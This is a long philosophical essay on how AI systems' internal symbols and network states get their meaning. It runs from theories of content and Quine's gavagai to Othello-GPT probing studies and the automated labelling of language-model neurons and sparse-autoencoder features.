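In a frog, function comes from evolution rather than from a designer. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will snap at a moving pellet as readily as at a fly. Millikan counts snapping at the pellet as an error, because snapping helped frogs to survive only when they caught food. Fodor objected that evolution can't determine whether the frog represents food or just something small and dark. Where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was an insect,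 so a frog that snapped at small dark things caught just as much food as one that snapped at food. Millikan can reply that frogs survived because what they caught was food, not because it was dark. That is a good reply, but philosophers who agree that function matters still disagree about what the frog's state means. Karen Neander, who also explained content by function, thought that it represents something small, dark and moving.

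The robot's record can't show whether G0034 is about dogs or their outlines, even though this looks like the easiest case. Only dogs have ever switched the symbol on, but a dog's outline was there every time. Fodor's test depends on cases that never came up. If a cardboard dog would switch on G0034 as easily as a real one, the symbol probably means the outline. If the robot also relies on barking, smell and movement, dogs are the most plausible thing these signs have in common.

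On Millikan's theory, G0034 means dog if the robot fetches a bowl of dog food whenever G0034 is active, and its makers kept this arrangement because it got dogs fed. If no part of the robot uses G0034, it has no content, however reliably dogs activate it. The functional theories also imply that an exact copy of the robot, assembled by accident, would represent nothing because it would have no history. Millikan and Dretske accept such results, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

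None of this gives G0034 a completely definite content, but the remaining candidates are similar. Putnam's argument showed that axioms alone could not rule out DOG standing for cats. Either theory rules this out for G0034, because cats don't switch it on.

### What pointing leaves open

The robot's observer has the same difficulty as Wittgenstein's learner, who may take "sepia" for the name of the paper. Quine gave a more extreme example in *Word and Object* (1960), in which a linguist studies a language that nobody has translated. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean a collection of connected rabbit parts, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as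 that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could translate it differently to suit each hypothesis.

Wilks might argue that contact with the world is no substitute for words, because pointing can't settle what a symbol means without a wider practice, and language is the practice people mostly rely on. But Quine thought the same problem arises for speakers of one language, so it affects "rabbit" as much as "gavagai". If contact with dogs can't settle whether G0034 means a dog or its connected parts, adding the gloss "dog" doesn't settle it either.

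The wider practice also need not be a language. If the robot puts down one bowl when one dog arrives and two when two arrive, it is treating each dog as a unit. That is easier to explain if G0034 is about dogs than if it is about legs and ears. Quine could redescribe the behaviour in terms of parts, but his account would be more complicated.

Infants seem to divide the world into objects before they learn words for them. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies had lost interest, they saw either a whole rod or two short pieces separated by a gap. They looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the partly hidden rod to be a single object.

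Some animals store more complicated information. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and wax worms. The birds prefer the worms, and four hours later they searched mainly for those. After about five days, jays that had learned that worms go bad searched for the peanuts instead. This is hard to explain unless the birds had stored what they hid, where they hid it and roughly how long ago.

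Neither the babies nor the jays got the content of their representations from a language. A sceptic can question how much content to read into a baby's gaze, and a jay surely has nothing that means exactly "wax worm", but imprecise content is still content. Harnad likewise says in *Representations on Representation* that animals and infants first learn to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating mushrooms and avoiding toadstools, and that naming comes later. Pylyshyn similarly objected that the theory that people think in their natural language would deny thought to animals and to children who can't yet speak. Wilks had partly conceded the point in 1975, when he granted that dogs reason about what they see without language.

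### Models trained on text

A language model trained on vast amounts of text and nothing else is very close to Harnad's impossible case, yet it can answer difficult questions about dogs. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, admits that anyone honest would have to say they were surprised by this, but maintains that ChatGPT doesn't understand. He thinks the ability to converse like a person wouldn't ground a machine's words unless the machine could also deal with things in the world like a person.

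The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree. They ask only whether language models' internal states can be about things in the world, not whether the models understand anything. They first reject Harnad's remedy as incomplete, because connecting a vector for the word "dog" with a vector for a picture of a dog only links two representations and doesn't explain how either is about dogs.

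Their own answer combines the two kinds of theory. It first requires a state to carry information about something, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A language model is one more link in such a chain. People who had met dogs wrote about them, and the model learned from what they wrote.

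The second requirement is a suitable history. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching text, which gives its states a function inside language. But developers then train chatbots further on people's judgements of their answers, including whether the answers are true. If training preserves a state because it helps the model give true answers about dogs, on this view the state has the function of carrying information about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some models trained only on text have grounded states. They conclude that CLIP, which learned from images and captions, probably does not, because nothing in its training rewarded truth.

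The weak point is that people judge the answers. They reward answers they believe, and most of these are true, so training can't easily distinguish "what is true about dogs" from "what the judges will accept". The frog example has the same problem. Tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a piece of code runs, would avoid it, but few facts about dogs can be tested this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough to give symbols meaning in narrow areas. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found that it had internal states that tracked the positions on the board.

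In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) accepts that people can ground most words through other words, but insists that they must ground some directly. An anonymous correspondent compared language models with blind people who learn about colours from others. Harnad answered that blind people understand these descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. He estimates that about a thousand directly grounded words would be enough, and thinks that a robot able to recognise and handle the things those words refer to would have a chance of meaning what it says.

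This answer also weakens the comparison with uranium. People borrow the meaning of "uranium" but not of "metal" or "heavy", whereas a model trained only on text borrows the meaning of every word. But Harnad asks what a system can do for itself, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its states carry information about, so a model could meet their requirements and fail his.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a position between them, arguing that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. On this account, the text they learn from already has content because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. The models add nothing to this connection and can only weaken it by making things up. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters, but holds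 that the problem is still unsolved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on the broader question of whether models understand language.

In a 2026 blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière now admit that a language model's complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from an animal. They also point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images and from a robot's joint positions and movements. Training preserves some states in these systems because they help the robot act successfully. These systems are the nearest real equivalents of the robot with G0034, and much of the dispute over borrowed content doesn't apply to them.

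Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also choose the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. That is true, and a functional theory probably has to allow such a device some content, as it does a thermostat. The objection would be serious if having content implied having a mind, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that it does.

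### Consequences for the two claims

If either theory of content is roughly right, the dependence claim is false as a general claim about symbols. G0034 can mean dog, or something close to it, in a robot that has never processed a word of English, because its meaning comes from what activates it and what the robot then does. A defender can point out that the robot's makers had purposes and a language, but that reply doesn't apply to the jays, which nobody designed.

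A weaker version of the claim holds for models trained only on text. Their vectors are connected to dogs only through what people have written, so without natural language those vectors would not be about dogs. But getting their content from language doesn't imply that each vector means the same as some word or sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of the content may be "alien", because a model may track features of the world that are useful for prediction but match no human concept.

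The claim about understanding holds up better. To find out whether G0034 means dog or only a dog's outline, an investigator can show the robot a cardboard dog and watch what it does. The robot's behaviour gives the answer, and the investigator needs words mainly to tell other people. This test can't be run on a model that processes only text, because everything that affects its internal states arrives as text. Anyone who wants to know what those states are about will have to read some of that text.

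## Neural networks as an alternative to symbols

A neural network may seem to avoid Wilks's choice between a word and an empty token, because it contains nothing that a person could mistake for a word. It consists of units, each with a number called its activation. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the strength (or weight) of the connection, adding up the results and applying a simple formula to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs, without anyone writing in a symbol such as DOG or G0034.

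A neural network can have one unit for dogs and another for cats. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. Each such unit is much like a gensym, except that it can be more or less active. In a distributed representation, by contrast, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

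### Two families in six units

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. They contain 104 facts involving twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. The network receives a person and a relationship and must activate the output units for the right people.

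The network's inputs carry no more information about the people than gensyms would. Each person has one input unit, so Colin's code is no more similar to his sister's than to an unrelated Italian's. But the network has to represent all 24 people in a layer of only six units, and it performs best if similar people get similar patterns in that layer.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. The test was small, but a network that had only learned which people tend to appear together would have done badly, because the person in each question had never appeared with the correct answer in training.

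One of the six units learned to distinguish English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network had not been given labels for generation or branch. None of the six units encoded sex, probably because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer.

To avoid "awkward questions" about whether a network really understands what "old" means, Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active. The list replaces a verbal description of the unit with a formal interpretation, like the set of animals assigned to DOG, and it has the same limitation. In these family trees, the members of the oldest generation are exactly the people with grandchildren, so the list can't show whether a unit encodes being old or being a grandparent.

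### Units below the level of words

Hinton's units happened to have short English glosses, but Smolensky (1988) argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that units generally won't. (Connectionism was the name for research that used such networks to model thinking.) Smolensky observed that AI researchers had given their symbols much the same meanings as English words, and he rejected this approach for units. He called the activities of single units subsymbols. On his account, a concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern of many subsymbols. He expected that only a description of the units could be complete and precise, and that a description in everyday concepts would have to approximate or leave something out.

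McCarthy, whose predicates Wilks had criticised for looking like English, found a subsymbolic level plausible enough to be worth exploring in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987).

One of Smolensky's examples is a network that produces the past tense of English verbs. People describe its task with words like "go" and "went", but its units encode features of sound such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". No single English word means that, but a phonetician can understand the phrase. A phrase may therefore be able to describe what a unit encodes even when no word can, and the expressibility claim requires only a phrase.

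His best-known example began with a suggestion that Pylyshyn made in a debate in 1984. To find a network's representation of coffee, Pylyshyn proposed, take its representation of a cup with coffee and subtract its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky worked this through with features like these:

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
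| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee specifically in a cup. A pattern derived from a can with coffee would not include the porcelain, and one derived from a tree with coffee would presumably not include the liquid. Smolensky concluded that many patterns represent coffee, and that they are similar enough for the network to treat them in similar ways. In a network like this, context changes the pattern itself, whereas the context of a symbol in a knowledge base consists of the other symbols around it.

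This could have prevented the mistake about milk, which happened because two authors used the symbol DRINK in different senses. A network might have one pattern for drink in a dairy and a somewhat different one in a pub, so that what it learned about licences would apply only weakly to milk. But a rule about drink is then not guaranteed to apply in every context, as it is in a program with a single DRINK symbol.

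### Reading a direction

A pattern of activations can have a clear description in natural language even when the individual units don't. Suppose that, in a network with two units, feature A produces the activations (0.6, 0.8) and feature B produces (0.8, −0.6). Both units respond to both features. Reading along A's direction means multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in A's pattern and adding the results. This gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 when A is present, and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 when only B is present.

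| What is present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading along A | Reading along B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| A at double strength, and B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |

Unit 1 has no useful gloss. An activation of 0.6 could come from A, or from B at three-quarters of its usual strength. If A is "dog" and B is "piano", the best possible gloss for the unit is "dog or piano". The direction (0.6, 0.8), however, can have the gloss "dog". So glosses may belong to directions, and someone who inspects a network one unit at a time could miss them all.

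### Who loves whom

Directions like these can show that several features are present, but in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a set of features can't represent a structured thought. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves Mary with three features: John as the one acting, loving, and Mary as the one acted on. Suppose it also represents the thought that Bill hates Sally, with three features of the same kind. The same six features would be active if the thoughts were that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.

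The designer could add more specific features, such as "loves Mary", but would soon need about as many features as there are sentences. The designer could instead build the features out of reusable parts with rules for combining them, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that those parts are symbols.

They base a more general argument on what they call systematicity. Nobody who speaks English can understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", and they think the same is true of thinking the two thoughts. They expect animals to be systematic too, since an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can presumably learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They explain this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network might be able to have both thoughts, but nothing about networks in general guarantees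 that one able to have the first can also have the second.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma: a network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of thought, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. If networks do contain such a language, Wilks's question about DOG applies to its symbols too.

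Pollack quickly replied in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*. He trained a compressor to combine the patterns for the parts of a phrase into one pattern of the same length as each part's, so that the result could itself become part of a larger phrase. For "the old dog", it would first combine "old" with "dog", then combine "the" with the result. He also trained a reconstructor to recover the parts from the combined pattern. In one experiment, Pollack stored statements such as "Pat thought that John knew that Mary loved John" in sixteen numbers each.

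Pollack then tested something close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example. Four nouns, John, Mary, Pat and "man", give sixteen statements of the form "X loved Y". He trained another network to turn the pattern for each statement into the pattern for "Y loved X". He trained it on twelve of the sixteen, and it got the other four right, even though it had no machinery for finding X and Y and exchanging them.

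This shows that a pattern can carry the structure of a statement without containing separate symbols side by side. But it is weak evidence of systematicity, because there were only four test cases and a network that has learned to reverse "love" may be unable to reverse "hate". Another of Pollack's networks, which learned phrase structures, could represent only 32 new ones. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether models like Pollack's met the challenge.

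### The same dispute about transformers

Current language models are transformers, a kind of network that keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word in its input. Each layer updates these vectors with information from one another. The vector for "Mary" in "John loves Mary" can therefore encode that Mary is the one loved, while the vector for "Sally" elsewhere in the text remains separate.

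Such networks can now clearly handle structured statements. Language models write long computer programs, which would fail to run or do the wrong thing if their symbols were in the wrong places. One well-known failure resembles a lack of systematicity. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent far more often than it could name the celebrity when given the parent. But this is a failure to recall a fact in the reverse direction, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about which thoughts a system can have. Models had little trouble with the reversal when the fact was in the prompt.

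Researchers have also begun to learn how transformers keep track of which people and things in a text belong together. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave language models short texts that paired people with places, such as Alice with France and Bob with Thailand. They found that the models added one vector to both members of the first pair and a different vector to both members of the second. When they exchanged these vectors, the models answered as if Alice lived in Thailand.

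The vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found closely resemble gensyms. All that matters is that the two members of a pair share a vector and that different pairs have different ones. The vector that links Alice to France represents neither of them and would work equally well for another pair.

The mechanism is more complicated in longer texts. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger reported in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that models relied partly on a pair's position in the text, but that this became unreliable for pairs in the middle of a long list. The models then combined it with other methods, such as looking up one member of the pair through the other. The evidence partly supports both sides of the old dispute. Transformers have reusable parts and a way to bind them, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said a thinking system must, but training produced the arrangement, and it works by degrees, unlike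 Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbols.

### Axes without labels

Whichever side is right, a network's representations are not much easier for a person to interpret than gensyms. The numbers (0.6, 0.8) mean as little to a reader as G0034, and if someone adds the gloss "dog", the reader is relying on English again. Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that the labels in a diagram of a network don't affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols in a symbolic program changes its behavior. But this is true only of inconsistent changes. Renaming DOG to G0034 throughout a symbolic program doesn't affect how it runs.

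The old complaint that Wilks recorded, about networks that work but that nobody understands, applies here. By "understood" he means "transparent and explicit". The complaint applies only partly to Hinton's network, because he looked inside it and found that it represented people's generations. But he could do this by eye because there were only six units and 24 people. Smolensky would add that an explanation doesn't have to use everyday concepts, since physicists explain the behaviour of complicated systems with equations. But an equation for a whole network may predict everything the network does without showing whether any part of it represents dogs.

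The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's contents have a meaning of their own, in the geometry of its activations. If each unit is an axis, every pattern of activation is a point in what philosophers call a state space. Training moves the points for similar things together, and the point for a typical dog ends up in the middle of the region for dogs. For Churchland, the content of a state is its position in this space. *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese article on his view of theories, recounts his example of a cord sticking out of a bush. Someone recognises it as a mouse's tail when the sight of it activates the pattern for a typical mouse.

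Fodor and Lepore objected in their book *Holism* (1992) that a position means nothing until somebody says what the axes measure. Two people could both have a state at (0.6, 0.8), but the states would differ in content if one person's axes measured size and tameness and the other's measured loudness and hairiness. Labeling the axes would distinguish the two states, but labels have content too, and the theory was supposed to explain where content comes from. Wilks made a similar objection to Fodor and Lepore themselves when he asked what anybody could learn from DOG without already reading it as a word.

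Smolensky had argued that vectors have an advantage that doesn't depend on labels, because some are close together and others far apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that almost any theory implies some measure of distance between representations, so the interesting question is whether that measure is the right one.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare the representations of different networks. An investigator gives two networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every pair of activation patterns in each network, and checks whether the two lists of distances are correlated. For the 24 people in Hinton's trees, each list would have 276 entries. The networks can have different numbers of units because the method doesn't match units in one network to units in the other. In a fuller paper in 2000, they reported that networks trained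 on the same classification task developed similar representations even when they had different numbers of hidden units and their inputs were encoded differently.

Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare brains with models. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons, which differ between animals.

The method answers Fodor and Lepore on one point, since it compares contents without labelled axes. But it uses shared inputs in place of labels, comparing the point that one network has for a given input with the point that the other has for the same input. The comparison therefore depends on more than geometry. Newman's objection applies to any attempt to do without shared inputs, as it did to the matching of embeddings.

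High similarity can also be an artifact of the test photographs. If every dog is photographed against grass and every piano against a wall, a network that sorts animals from instruments will have much the same distances between its representations of the photographs as a network that sorts lawns from walls. An investigator could tell the two networks apart by showing both a piano on a lawn.

### The board in the list of moves

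The board game Othello has become the standard test of what a network represents when it has seen only uninformative tokens. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

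In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. The tokens were arbitrary labels that did not indicate that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5, or that discs have colours. After training on about 20 million games of random legal moves, the network predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries.

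The model hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the total, and this copy still almost never predicted an illegal move in those games.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately on a finished network's activations to predict something they already know. Here the probe was given the network's 512 activations at some point in a game and was trained to predict whether a particular square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, as in reading along A's direction. A nonlinear probe has its own layer of units, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

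| Network | Kind of probe | Labels | Squares correct, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 74% |
| Trained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 80% |
| Trained | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98% |
| Trained | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | More than 99% |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues. A probe got 74% even on the untrained network, which had random weights, because the activations depend on the moves and the moves alone reveal a good deal about the board. For instance, a square that no player has named yet is empty unless it is one of the four in the centre. The linear probe did little better on the trained network, so the network seemed to have stored the board in a form too complicated for a linear probe to read.

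Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that the labels were the problem. The network predicts a move for whichever player is next, and the rules are the same for both, so whether a disc belongs to that player is more useful to record than its colour. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right more than 99% of the time.

Suppose the reading along some direction is 1 when the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. If players never miss a turn, a black disc on C4 gives these readings:

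| Player about to move | Disc on C4 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | White | 1 |

Black and white discs each produce both readings, so no cut-off separates the colours. A nonlinear probe can succeed by also computing whose turn it is and reversing the reading when White is next to move. It then identifies the colours correctly, but it has computed them itself from what the network stored.

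Decoding, which means predicting a property from a network's activations, has a general weakness. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, or even that the network has put it in a usable form. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed the problem in 2019 by assigning random labels to words. A nonlinear probe learned to predict these labels from a language network's activations almost as well as it predicted real parts of speech.

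An intervention is better evidence, because researchers change the activations and observe what the network does next. Li and colleagues altered them until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network relied on that part of its activations, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, its predictions averaged about 0.1 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, versus about 2.7 without the intervention.

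Some of the altered boards could never arise in a real game, and the intervention worked about equally well on those, so the network can't have been relying on positions memorized from training. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, pushing the activations along the direction for "mine" or "yours".

Interventions also have a weakness, because a large enough one can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. But they test whether another part of the system uses the state to perform its function, which Millikan's theory requires and decoding can't reveal. In Othello-GPT, later layers use the record of the board to compute legal moves. On a functional theory of content, that is a good reason to say that the direction is about the disc on C4, at least as it figures in these lists of moves.

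The experiments also show that a gloss can help researchers think of the right hypothesis, which supports the understanding claim as a description of how people work. The obvious words, "black" and "white", were wrong. Nobody could have noticed this from the numbers alone, and a probe finds only the distinctions its labels mark. But the labels didn't have to be English. A program worked out from the rules which squares belonged to the player about to move, so the probe learned from a formal interpretation, and "mine" is a convenient name for it. The network had been using this distinction before anybody thought of a word for it, which counts against the dependence claim.

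Two findings complicate the claim that the network contains a board. Nanda and colleagues had noticed that late in a game the network often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board. In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that Othello-GPT computes the board with a large number of separate rules, many of which concern only a few squares. A person could state each rule in a sentence, but the complete account would be a very long list, with no single statement of how discs change colour.

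In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less favourable result the same year in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They took a network trained on Othello, trained it further on small new tasks, and examined how it generalised. It tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When reconstructing a board, it often got discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. "The state of the board" may therefore overstate what the network represents. A longer description, "the features of the board that affect the next move", is closer to what the network keeps most reliably and to what its training rewarded.

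## Describing a network's learned features in words

The researchers who probed Othello-GPT knew the rules of the game, so they could list in advance what the network might track. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which may have learned features for dogs, closing brackets, the tone of legal letters and many other things. Researchers therefore have to find each feature as well as the words for it. There are far too many features to examine by hand, so they have other language models write most of the glosses. They call a short gloss of this kind a label.

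### How a feature gets a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They labelled its neurons, meaning single units in the parts of a transformer that process each word's vector separately. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run a large amount of text through GPT-2 and collect the passages on which the neuron is most active.
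2. Show some of these passages to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation at each word, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other passages, and ask it to predict how active the neuron will be at each word.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. This is the label's score, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if the label is no help.

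OpenAI reported in an announcement with the same title that GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its labels, but people still wrote better ones.

OpenAI also pointed out that these labels describe only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. A neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

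Later work has kept the basic procedure but changed most of its parts. The labelling models are cheaper or better, the tests are harder, and for several years most researchers labelled something other than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

They did so because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, many neurons are like the unit best described as "dog or piano", and a better labelling model won't help.

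An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes in another network's activations and has a very large inner layer, but training penalises it for using many inner units at once, so it learns to rebuild each set of activations from only a few units. Its output is the sum of the active units' contributions, each of which is a multiple of that unit's fixed direction. In the earlier example, feature A was the direction (0.6, 0.8) and feature B was (0.8, −0.6). Given the activations (1.4, 0.2), a successful sparse autoencoder would recover both features, each with a multiple of 1, since (0.6, 0.8) + (0.8, −0.6) = (1.4, 0.2).

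Researchers treat each inner unit as a feature. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the training rewards accurate reconstruction from few units, and would succeed just as well if nobody could understand the resulting features. A newly trained feature therefore has a number but no description, and researchers label it afterwards by the same steps they use for a neuron. EleutherAI estimated that its open-source tools could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

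### How a poor label gets a good score

Suppose a feature is labeled "dogs", and researchers test it on 10,100 texts, of which 100 are about dogs. It fires on 90 of the dog texts and on 200 of the others. Anyone who used the feature to find texts about dogs would mostly find texts about something else, because only 90 of its 290 firings, or 31%, are on dog texts. This is true even though the feature fires on 90% of the dog texts and only 2% of the others.

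The same feature can look much better or worse depending on how the researchers count:

| What they count | Firings on dog texts | Firings on other texts | Share about dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firings, 100 dog texts and 10,000 others | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| All firings, 100 dog texts and 100 others | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| Strong firings only, 100 dog texts and 10,000 others | 85 | 15 | 85% |

The second row keeps the feature's rates the same and changes only the mix of texts. The third row assumes that most of the firings on other texts are weak, and leaves those out. Leaving them out is reasonable if weak firings have little effect on what the network does, which researchers have to find out separately.

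The 2023 scoring method was even more lenient. It based each score on ten passages, the five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. If the five most active passages are all about dogs, the label "dogs" can only be wrong on the random five. There is about a 90% chance that the feature and the label agree on all five random passages, so this label would usually get a nearly perfect score.

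Testing a neuron's label on random passages can miss errors in the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron labeled "years 2000 and 2001" that fires on "2000" but not on "2001". Random passages rarely contain "2001", so testing on them almost never reveals the error.

They therefore tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron fires on everything its label covers, and whether the label covers everything the neuron fires on. For the first test, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label.

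On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the firings. For the "dogs" feature, the two figures would be 90% and 31%. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a mention of Wednesday but not on one of Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the original score and the new measure was −0.1, so a higher score did not indicate a better label. All 300 had high original scores, which would weaken any correlation, but these were supposed to be GPT-4's best labels.

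Huang and colleagues also intervened on a model's activations, as the Othello researchers had. For example, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If its "year" neurons carry the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On tasks of this kind, which included changing verb tenses and naming capital cities, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except for those labelled as being about numbers, which had more. Neurons chosen because their activity matched the relevant words had far more effect, so the neurons did contain the information, but the labels were a bad guide to which ones. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

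Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30% of the labels for GPT-2 contain the phrase "related to". The label "pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on lasagne. People could settle this kind of ambiguity by discussing it, but they can't get a clarification from the labelling model. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, may be a better medium for explanations than English.

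If they are right, the understanding claim is doubtful, because the best way to know what a feature represents would be to state it in something other than a natural language. A short program can specify exactly which words begin with "an", but nobody can write one that recognises every text about dogs. The most accurate program available for that may be another neural network, which itself needs explaining.

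### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people behind the GPT-2 labels, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons. Much of the evidence for it came from InceptionV1, an early image network in which people could make sense of hardly any neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a single feature, a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

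For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 had counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

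Many of a neuron's supposedly unrelated jobs can be explained by how the neuron developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Another neuron fires on the *Titanic* and on seemingly unrelated passages. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it only used earlier words.

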